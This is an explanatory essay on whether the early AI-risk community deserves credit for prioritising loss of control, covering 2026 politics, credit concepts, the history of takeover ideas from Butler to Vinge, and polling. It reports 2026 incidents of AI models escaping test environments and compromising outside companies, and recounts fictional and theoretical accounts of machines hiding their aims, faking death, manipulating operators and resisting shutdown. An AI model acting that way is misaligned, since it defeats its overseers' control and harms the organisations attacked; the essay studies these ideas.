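# Was the early priority on AI risk a default conclusion that deserves little credit?

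## What does it mean to call the priority on AI risk a default conclusion?

AI risk broadly means the harm that artificial intelligence might do. The part people have argued about longest is loss of control, the possibility that people build AI systems more capable than themselves, fail to direct them, and cannot take back the power those systems have gained. Around 2000, when no computer could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph, a small number of writers, researchers and donors began to treat this as one of the greatest dangers of the century. In 2026, members of the US Congress and the heads of the largest AI companies discuss it in public. People disagree about how much credit the early group deserves for making it a priority so early.

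Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) uses a slightly more demanding definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The basic worry is that someone will build AGI, superintelligence will follow while alignment is still unsolved, and humans will permanently lose control over decisions about the future. That loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

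The early risk community means the people and organisations that treated loss of control over advanced AI as a leading danger between about 2000 and 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Yudkowsky started the online forum LessWrong in 2009. A handful of donors paid for most of this work. The *Timeline of AI safety* records closer ties in 2013 with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. For 2014, it lists Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and public attention from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. That year is a sensible cutoff because anyone who took up the cause later was joining a debate already in the newspapers.

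### How central the concern is in late 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but it shows that fear of machine takeover has reached proposed federal law, and several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

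On November 30, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI Claude, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He also proposed blocking the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down enough to steer.

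On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had temporarily halted the training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reprints Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

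It is easier for companies to announce a concern than to act on it. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models through the autumn despite calls to slow down. So the concern is central to what these companies tell the public and has begun to take up some of their time and money, but it does not yet determine the industry's pace.

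Not everybody shares it, either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on November 10, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the models. They object that AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both imagine a superintelligence that overcomes every such bottleneck. They treat alignment as one defence among many and want societal resilience, which they call the most neglected, to become central. Kapoor and Narayanan had been blunter in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

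President Donald Trump dissented in a different way. On September 14 he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* notes that he had some support from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has described the risks as overblown. Trump's tone softened over the autumn, and his administration's actions fit that tone better than the September post. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions his plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord on superintelligence that favours placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

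People with power have not reached a consensus on loss of control, so the question about credit concerns how it became a central subject of argument among them.

### The default claim and its three parts

The default claim is that concern about AI risk, and work on it, would have arisen anyway, so those who made it a priority early deserve little special credit. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued this in 2026 in reply to *The AI people have been right a lot*, in which Dylan Matthews took back doubts he had voiced as a journalist in 2015. The commenter pointed out that dangerous superintelligent machines were all over popular culture long before most people had heard of AI safety, in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Given how good language models have become, the commenter said,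 the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements about AI without a safety movement. The commenter also argued that because customers do not want a black box, a company that wants to sell a reliable product has its own reasons to look inside its models and check them for bad behaviour.

The commenter could have made a stronger case, since scientists also had the idea early. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, both pioneers of computing, warned about machines outstripping people decades before 2000. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces thinking machines in fiction back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and notes that the proposal for the 1956 summer project that gave the field its name already included "self-improvement" by machines. Intelligence also gave humans their power over other animals, so the danger of building something more intelligent looks hard to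 miss. On this account, the early risk community was a few years ahead of many others who were heading toward the same conclusion.

It is a good argument, and it is also a conjecture. The commenter admitted to knowing little about what the safety movement does, and offered no account of how the alternative history would have gone. It also runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

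1. The idea was common. By 2000 plenty of people had met the thought that machines might outgrow human control.
2. The priority followed easily from the idea. Anyone who had met the thought and considered it for a while would have ranked it among the most important problems to work on.
3. The world would have reached the priority in time without early advocates.

Almost nobody disputes that the idea of dangerous AI was common, at least as a story, but it is much less clear that the priority followed from it. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* describes the first two *Terminator* films as being, in part, about the alignment problem. It also mentions a student who wanted a career in AI safety and complained that most of his peers at a top school weren't even thinking about the subject. Those peers had presumably heard of the *Terminator*. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates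 the gap between knowing the story and making the risk a priority. Someone who knows the film well could still reject any of the beliefs the priority requires: that such machines are possible within a relevant span of time, that they would not turn out safe by themselves, that somebody can do something useful about it now, and that doing so is better than other uses of the effort.

A separate possibility is that people would have converged on the priority without early advocates, even if hardly anyone had thought about the danger beforehand, because accidents can persuade people. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to recent incidents. OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models reached the internet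 from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. These incidents would have given a senator reason to act even if he had never seen a science fiction film or read Bostrom.

Conversely, governments sometimes do little about a danger even when it is familiar and its importance is easy to see. Before 2020, most people had seen a film about a pandemic and public health experts ranked the threat high, yet many countries were unprepared for Covid-19.

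The commenter's own examples show how hard it is to test the third claim by looking at the world as it is. Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI in May 2026. Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* (2026) describes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, standing beside him at the Vatican, and Olah is one of the people Matthews met at an EA conference in 2015. The Tribune reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developers should not train systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would stay under human control. The *Timeline of AI safety* counts the founding of his company in 2015 among the steps by which AI safety became mainstream. Neither the Pope nor the Security Council is therefore a clean example of an institution reaching the concern independently, though these links don't prove that either needed the prompting.

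The default claim also depends heavily on the words "in time." Suppose that without the early risk community, governments and companies had taken up loss of control only after the incidents of 2026. The claim would then be right that they would take up the problem, but wrong by about a decade about when. Whether a decade matters depends on how long the research takes and how soon dangerous systems appear, so anyone who asserts the third claim needs to estimate the delay.

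### Two kinds of credit

"Deserves credit" can mean two things. Foresight credit is for judging well, measured by how much better someone did than a stated baseline. The baseline is what an ordinary informed person, or a simple rule, would have concluded at the time with the same information. Causal credit is for making a difference, measured by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that person or group (the counterfactual).

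An invented example shows the difference between forecasting better than a baseline and affecting what happens. In the example, someone asks in 2000 whether the heads of leading AI companies will, by 2026, publicly call for limits on AI because they fear losing control of it. An informed outsider, who serves as the baseline, gives this a 10% chance. A retired engineer gives it 60%, writes the number in a diary and shows it to nobody. The event happens, so the outcome counts as 1. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The outsider scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the engineer (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The engineer's forecast was much more accurate than the baseline, but it had no effect on events because nobody else saw it.

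Suppose a television host tosses a coin on the same question, gets heads, and announces on air that the event will certainly happen. A rich viewer believes him and pays for safety research ten years before anyone else would have. The host earns causal credit for those ten years. He also earns a perfect score on this one question, but only by luck. Over many questions where the event happens one time in ten, his coin would average an error of 0.5, against 0.09 for the outsider who says 10% every time. We therefore need a run of forecasts, or a look at the reasoning behind them, to distinguish good judgement from a lucky toss.

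The three parts of the default claim affect these credits differently. If the idea was common and the priority followed easily, the baseline was already high and the early risk community can have beaten it only by a little, which would shrink its foresight credit. If the world would have got there in time regardless, the outcome was overdetermined, meaning that it had several sufficient causes and removing any one would not have prevented it. That would shrink the community's causal credit but not its foresight credit. Another reader in the same forum discussion reached roughly this second view. This reader had thought that AI would amount to nothing and that a forecast of AGI by 2047 was ludicrously optimistic, but now granted that the safety community had been right about AI progress, if anything too cautious, and left open whether it had changed much about the risk.

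Causal credit can also be negative. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj argues that people who worried early about AI later sped up its development. They helped invent the training method that turned raw language models into usable assistants, and they showed that the models improve predictably with scale, which made enormous training runs a safer investment. He concedes that all this might have happened without them. If they did speed up AI, they could deserve considerable credit for their foresight but blame for how they acted on it.

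To earn credit for foresight, a forecast must also come true, and the early risk community's record is mixed. It held that AI would become enormously powerful, and also that it could escape human control with catastrophic results. Events have borne out the first belief. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI, according to WPXI. The second belief has much less support. AI systems have broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, the kind of behaviour the community warned about. But the attack on one of those companies, Hugging Face, did little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, and no AI catastrophe has occurred. Someone who predicted in 2005 that AI would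 be among the most important technologies of the century has already been proved right, but the prediction that it would probably end in disaster has not come true and may never do so.

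## Who foresaw machine takeover before 2000, and what came of it?

The first part of the default claim, that the idea of machine takeover was already common by 2000, is the easiest to check, because the people who had the idea wrote it down. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, searched the old literature for the first appearance of each argument about AI risk. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) covers 1863 to 1993. When a reader doubted that this was worth his time, he replied that the history might reduce hero worship and would help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions about AI independently. He admitted that he had found no good idea in the old sources that he had not already met elsewhere.

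His list is biased because it includes only people who had the thought. It can show that the idea was around, but not how many of their colleagues heard it and were unconcerned.

### Butler, Eliot and the "electronic brain"

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, who had been reading Charles Darwin. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding much faster than nature could. He expected machines to end up with "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", gradually and without a revolt, as more people spent their lives tending them. People would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would treat people kindly because they would need somebody to feed them, mend them and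 help them reproduce. Butler recommended destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was already impossible, our servitude had begun.

It is hard to know how much of this he meant, since in the same letter he admires the watch as a beautiful little animal and muses about a fertile union between two steam engines.

George Eliot took up the theme in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator fears that machines will repair and reproduce themselves until they crowd out humanity. He adds that the machines might not be conscious, so complex activity would continue on the planet with nobody aware of it. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill everyone but one man.

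Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is closer to what people worry about now, because its machines never rebel. They follow their rule to serve and obey people and guard them from harm so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Muehlhauser counts this as the first case of what Bostrom later called perverse instantiation, where a machine fulfils its instructions in a way its makers would hate.

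By then newspapers were writing about real computers. On 31 October 1946 Lord Mountbatten told the British Institution of Radio Engineers that scientists believed they could build an "electronic brain". He described machines with memory and judgement that would play mediocre chess, and announced a "revolution of the mind". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the response in *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press). Some scientists were wildly optimistic, while newspapers warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and that humans might sink into serfdom or die out. When the public saw a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer, the press called it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

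Experts tried to reassure the public. Within a week of Mountbatten's speech, the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object to the term "electronic brain". Computers, he wrote, "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". A few days later Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and Turing's director at the National Physical Laboratory, agreed, writing that the new machines would increase the need for thought, not replace it. Gonçalves (2023) reconstructs this exchange in *Irony with a Point* and shows that Turing disliked the official line. In a lecture the following February, Turing agreed that people had so far used computers only as slaves, on jobs worked out in advance, but asked whether that always had to be the case.

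There was popular alarm about machine takeover when hardly anyone had seen a computer. Hartree replied that a machine does only what somebody tells it to do, and that became the stock answer for the next two decades.

### Was Turing in earnest?

Turing's most famous remarks on the subject come from two talks he gave in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", he asked what would become of us if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. He thought that we would feel greatly humbled as a species even if we could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that thinking machines would soon surpass our abilities, would never die, and would sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 satirical novel in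 which Butler had expanded on his letter.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks reads this as a warning, and in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) he names Turing alongside Good as an originator of the idea of superintelligence. Proudfoot thinks Turing was making fun of people who were frightened, and calls him "a voice of sanity" in the hysteria of the 1940s. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the passages "comic-strip stuff". The disagreement goes back to Turing's lifetime. In 1949 he told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect in every field. A Benedictine monk wrote in to urge responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from him, and the *British Medical Journal* guessed that he probably did not mean to be taken too seriously.

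Both camps quote Turing selectively. Wilks quotes the sentence about feeling humbled and the one about a new danger that "can give us anxiety", but omits what comes between them. There Turing compared the danger to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, and said that the machines would come, if at all, within the next millennium. The Oxford University Press post includes the comparison with the pig and the rat, but reports that Turing called the prospect "remote", when his phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote". Proudfoot also takes Turing's mention of *Erewhon* as a signal that the line about the pig and the rat was ironic, but the two come from different talks.

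As a whole, the passage is an argument about time that includes a joke. We don't worry about rats because they would need millions of years to overtake us, but machines might need less than a thousand, so we can't dismiss them in the same way.

Gonçalves offers a third reading, which fits the texts better. He argues that Turing sincerely believed machines would overtake people, and aimed his irony at intellectuals in commanding positions, who had the most to lose. Gonçalves finds that Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests he was serious. In the 1947 lecture, Turing predicted that the experts in charge of computers would protect their jobs with "well chosen gibberish". He seems to have liked the prospect of machines humbling such people.

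If that is right, Turing foresaw machines taking control, meant what he said, and did not see it as a disaster that somebody should prevent. In 1948 he had listed people's unwillingness to accept intellectual rivals among the "purely emotional" objections to intelligent machines, which he thought hardly needed refuting. His remarks show that the idea was respectable enough for a great scientist to broadcast, but they are poor evidence that he gave it any priority.

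### Wiener and Good work out the argument

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 an editor at *The New York Times* asked him for an article on the coming machine age. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener predicted that machines would carry out people's requests as given, even when people should have asked for something else. The editor turned down two drafts and the article never ran.

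Ten years later he gave the argument as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* published it as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960). He argued that a machine could act in ways its maker had not foreseen and might not understand, contrary to the stock answer that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody has put in. His evidence was IBM's programs for playing checkers (draughts), which reviewed the games they had played and changed the weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

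Wiener then considered what happens when such a machine is also fast. He thought we can in principle understand any machine we build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. An off switch helps only if we know in time that we should use it. He compared lacking this knowledge to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because the muscles send back no information about where the limbs are. He concluded that if we can't interfere once the machine has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we really want.

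In one of his examples, a bottle factory run for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also pointed to an old contradiction in slavery, which is that masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

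This is a large part of the alignment problem, and Wiener, a famous scientist, had set it out in a leading journal with a working program as evidence. Newspapers covered it. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied that "A machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that nobody has put in. This was an odd position for Samuel to take, since his program had already learned to beat him. He also missed the point of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. But Wiener, who died in 1964, offered no programme of work. He closed by asking scientists to use their imagination and to stop assuming that faster is always better.

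I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. John von Neumann had come close to it in 1949, when he argued that above a certain level of complexity, machines could build machines more complex than themselves. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once people have a machine good enough to design a better one, they can set it to do so, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the result might be "Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

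Good was less grave in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He wanted the world to end up with a single machine, an oracle controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to hold a summit by satellite and join together, which he cheerfully called a possible route to world government. He also remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a better one. The idea that a machine may have reasons to protect itself and its goals became central to the case for AI risk much later. Good dealt with the problem in two sentences, proposing to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about a selfish machine.

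Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is strange, because Good was hoping to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. The journalist James Barrat points out that people who quote the paper usually leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he connects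 the opening to Good's experience of the war, in which computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal enemy.

In 1970 Good finally wrote about control at some length. People had told him that we could always switch off the power, and he replied with a story, which Muehlhauser reprints. In it, the machine recommends its own operators, suggesting good pay and older men who aren't afraid of losing their jobs. Then it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must watch the machines' motivation, as we should with politicians.

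### Arms races, a hidden worm and Vinge

Good had imagined the American and Soviet machines joining forces to benefit mankind. D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus* used nearly the same plot for a horror story, in which the two superpowers' defence computers link up and use the missiles they control to rule the planet.

A writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, made the underlying argument the same year. A government that builds a superhuman machine will want its advice on national policy. If the government restricts the machine's information, the advice will be poor, and if it doesn't, it has in effect handed over the country. A nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so they must either hand over control as well or submit. In this account, competition alone leads governments to give up control, even if nobody is foolish or wicked.

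Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) added concealment. Its central character is a program that spreads between computers by hacking, makes itself more intelligent, and tries to survive and acquire resources. When people come after it, it fakes its death so it can keep growing in secret. Muehlhauser calls this a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's name for the moment when a machine that has behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending. The label is fair, but it dates from some 35 years after the novel. Readers in 1977 had a thriller about one clever program, which gave them no particular reason to think that intelligent machines in general might hide.

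The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threaten our existence but wanted to hurry towards them anyway. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued that sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or something worse will come along, and that only a culture that grows fast enough can hope to survive it. Good, who also accepted the danger, opened his 1960s paper with a similar argument for building the machines soon.

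In March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought together most of the case for worrying about machine takeover in an address to a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and listed human extinction among the possible results. He did not think anyone could confine such an intelligence. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, you would surely find a way out over some years of your own time. He thought that building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. He also thought governments could not stop its development, even if all of them were in deadly fear of it, because whoever gave up an advance in automation would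 only ensure that somebody else got it first.

### What the early writers left out

By 1977, writers had described in print an intelligence explosion, the failure of the off switch, a machine that hides its aims and an arms race that nobody can leave. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone nevertheless regard most thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. They say this changed in the following decade, when Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others began to treat an AI as an agent that picks whatever action best serves its goals.

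Later writers turned these stories into general arguments. Ryan's program wants to survive because the plot requires it. Steve Omohundro later argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. The earlier writers also had no settled view of what a superior machine would want. Butler assumed that the machines would be morally better than us, with no jealousy, greed or impure desires. Bostrom later argued that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine wouldn't necessarily be kind just because it was intelligent.

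Calling the early warnings "speculative" is a little unfair to Wiener, who reasoned from an existing program that people could play against. The formal work after 2000 was also about machines that did not exist. But the warnings before 2000 lacked a problem that anyone could work on. Good told people to give the machines the right aim and to watch their motivation, but did not say how. In 1982 he observed that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, and suggested that we might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it about ethics.

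The warnings also did not accumulate. Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". That was fair to the paper Vinge quoted, but Good had written about extermination in 1959, and in 1970 about a machine that has its opponents executed. Vinge seems not to have known either text, though he had thought about the subject more than almost anybody. If there had been a field with journals and meetings, he would have come across them.

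### Why nothing followed

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine, which he expected within a few decades. He argued that it was not too early to start, because the consequences would be enormous even if the chance of getting such a machine soon was small. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

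Nobody seems to have founded the association Good asked for. The first organisation that came close to it, the Singularity Institute, opened 30 years after his request. His paper attracted some attention because he let slip details of his secret war work with Turing. The first article to cite it for its discussion of superintelligence appears to date from 2012.

AI researchers were discussing the social consequences of their field three years after Good made his proposal, but there is no sign that they took it up. According to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), that year's international conference on AI gave three sessions to the field's funding, applications and impact, and one paper surveyed expert opinion on likely applications and their effects. The *Notes* cite studies of health care and urban information systems, among other works, which suggests the kind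 of impact that people had in mind.

One explanation is that the machines were too weak for anybody to worry. This fits Turing, who said in 1952 that a computer would need at least 100 years to pass his test. It probably also explains why most AI researchers, who knew how little their programs could do, didn't listen to Wiener or Good. It doesn't explain Good himself, who had guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978 and in the mid-1960s still thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2000. Weak machines also weren't enough to rule out action, because the Singularity Institute's founders started work when machines were still weak.

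People saw the danger quickly, which counts against another explanation, that it is counterintuitive and took decades of thought to see. Butler foresaw it within four years of *On the Origin of Species*, and newspapers raised the idea within weeks of hearing about electronic brains. People did find it hard to give up a different intuition, that a machine only does what it is told. Hartree and Samuel, both experts, held it. Good recalled it as a cliché of computing symposia, usually with the joke that a computer does what its program tells it to "except when it goes wrong". Anyone who held this intuition could dismiss every warning about takeover as fiction.

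A third suggestion, that the pioneers were concerned but did not act, is true of Wiener and Good but does not explain why they didn't act. Good and Moravec thought humanity needed the machine to survive. Vinge thought nobody could prevent it, and put his hopes in closer partnerships between people and computers. Good eventually despaired. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that in his famous sentence about survival depending on the machine, "survival" should perhaps read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat believes only Good's assistant knew it existed. Someone who thinks the machine is humanity's best hope, or that nothing can stop it, has little reason to found an association for dealing with its dangers.

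AI was a tiny field, which may also help explain why nobody took up Good's proposal. If only a very small share of any field's members ever work on its worst outcomes, that share might have been one or two people in AI, perhaps just Wiener and Good, though nobody has counted carefully enough to know.

The first part of the default claim is therefore true, and the evidence for it is stronger than its defenders usually present. They tend to cite films when they could cite *Science*, the BBC and a symposium sponsored by NASA. But in the 137 years between Butler's letter and the founding of the Singularity Institute, nobody made machine takeover an organised priority.

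## Did science fiction help people take the danger seriously?

Hardly anyone read Good's proposal for an association, but films about the same danger drew large audiences. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down. In *The Terminator*, a defence network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. Such films could have helped the early risk community, because most people already knew what a machine takeover was. They could also have hurt it by making it easy for critics to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

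### What people told pollsters before ChatGPT

In 1987, three years after *The Terminator*, the pollster Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good. According to Monmouth University, which later repeated the question, 39% expected more harm, 20% more good and 29% equal amounts. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls, reports that 42% expected more harm when the question was repeated in 2015, and 41% in January 2023. So the share of pessimists hardly changed in 35 years, a period that included the release of *Terminator 2* and *The Matrix*, although the share of optimists fell by half. Perhaps films had already influenced opinion by 1987, or perhaps they never had much effect. It's hard to tell, because there is no poll from before such stories existed.

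Monmouth's 2015 poll also found that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that artificially intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence, while 55% were not. Business Insider reported a British survey from around 2016 in which more than a third of people saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Other pollsters worded the question differently and got quite different figures. In 2017, Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans whether they agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, and 50% agreed while 31% disagreed. But 51% of the same sample supported AI research, which is odd if half the country really thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Some may have agreed because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. In 2018, 32% of 1,535 people told the Brookings Institution that AI was a threat to humans and 24% said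 it was not. In April 2019, the pollster Scott Rasmussen found that 57% of US voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race, according to Hot Air's *Poll* (2019).

The most careful survey of the period is by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who questioned 2,000 American adults in 2018. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person, and asked how it would affect humanity overall in the long run. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected it to be good and 18% didn't know.

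Zhang and Dafoe also asked when such machines would arrive. The public's pooled answers gave a 50% chance that they would arrive by 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given the same chance by 2061, though for a stricter definition. So in 2018 ordinary Americans expected powerful AI decades earlier than the experts did, and more of them expected it to be harmful than beneficial. Those are two of the main beliefs behind the priority on AI risk. Yet when Zhang and Dafoe asked in the same survey which problems in governing AI mattered most, people put privacy and cyberattacks near the top and did not treat alignment as a priority.

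These polls can't isolate the effect of fiction, because most of them date from after the publicity of 2014. In December 2014, for example, a YouGov poll prompted by Stephen Hawking's warning earlier that month found that about 40% of Americans under 30 expected AI to wipe out humanity. Their answers must have reflected both Hawking's warning and fictional AIs such as Skynet.

### Being worried and doing something about it

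Worry has since grown a lot. Monmouth University (2023) repeated its question in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and found that the share of Americans worried about a risk to human existence had risen from 44% to 55%. In September 2026, after employees of AI companies had warned in public that AI could kill everyone, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Of 2,064 adults Politico polled the same month, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

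Old films are a poor explanation for this rise, since people had been watching them all along. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%, even though both groups grew up with films like *Terminator*. Recent events and party politics seem to explain these changes better.

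All these people were answering pollsters who had raised the subject. Fear of extinction or takeover looks less prominent in polls that let people compare AI's dangers with each other or with other issues. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. But 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Even now, then, the takeover that films portray is the main fear of only a minority.

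The best evidence on priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of other voters, and the gap means little with numbers this small and rounded. Expecting extinction had almost no effect on whether a voter ranked AI as a top issue.

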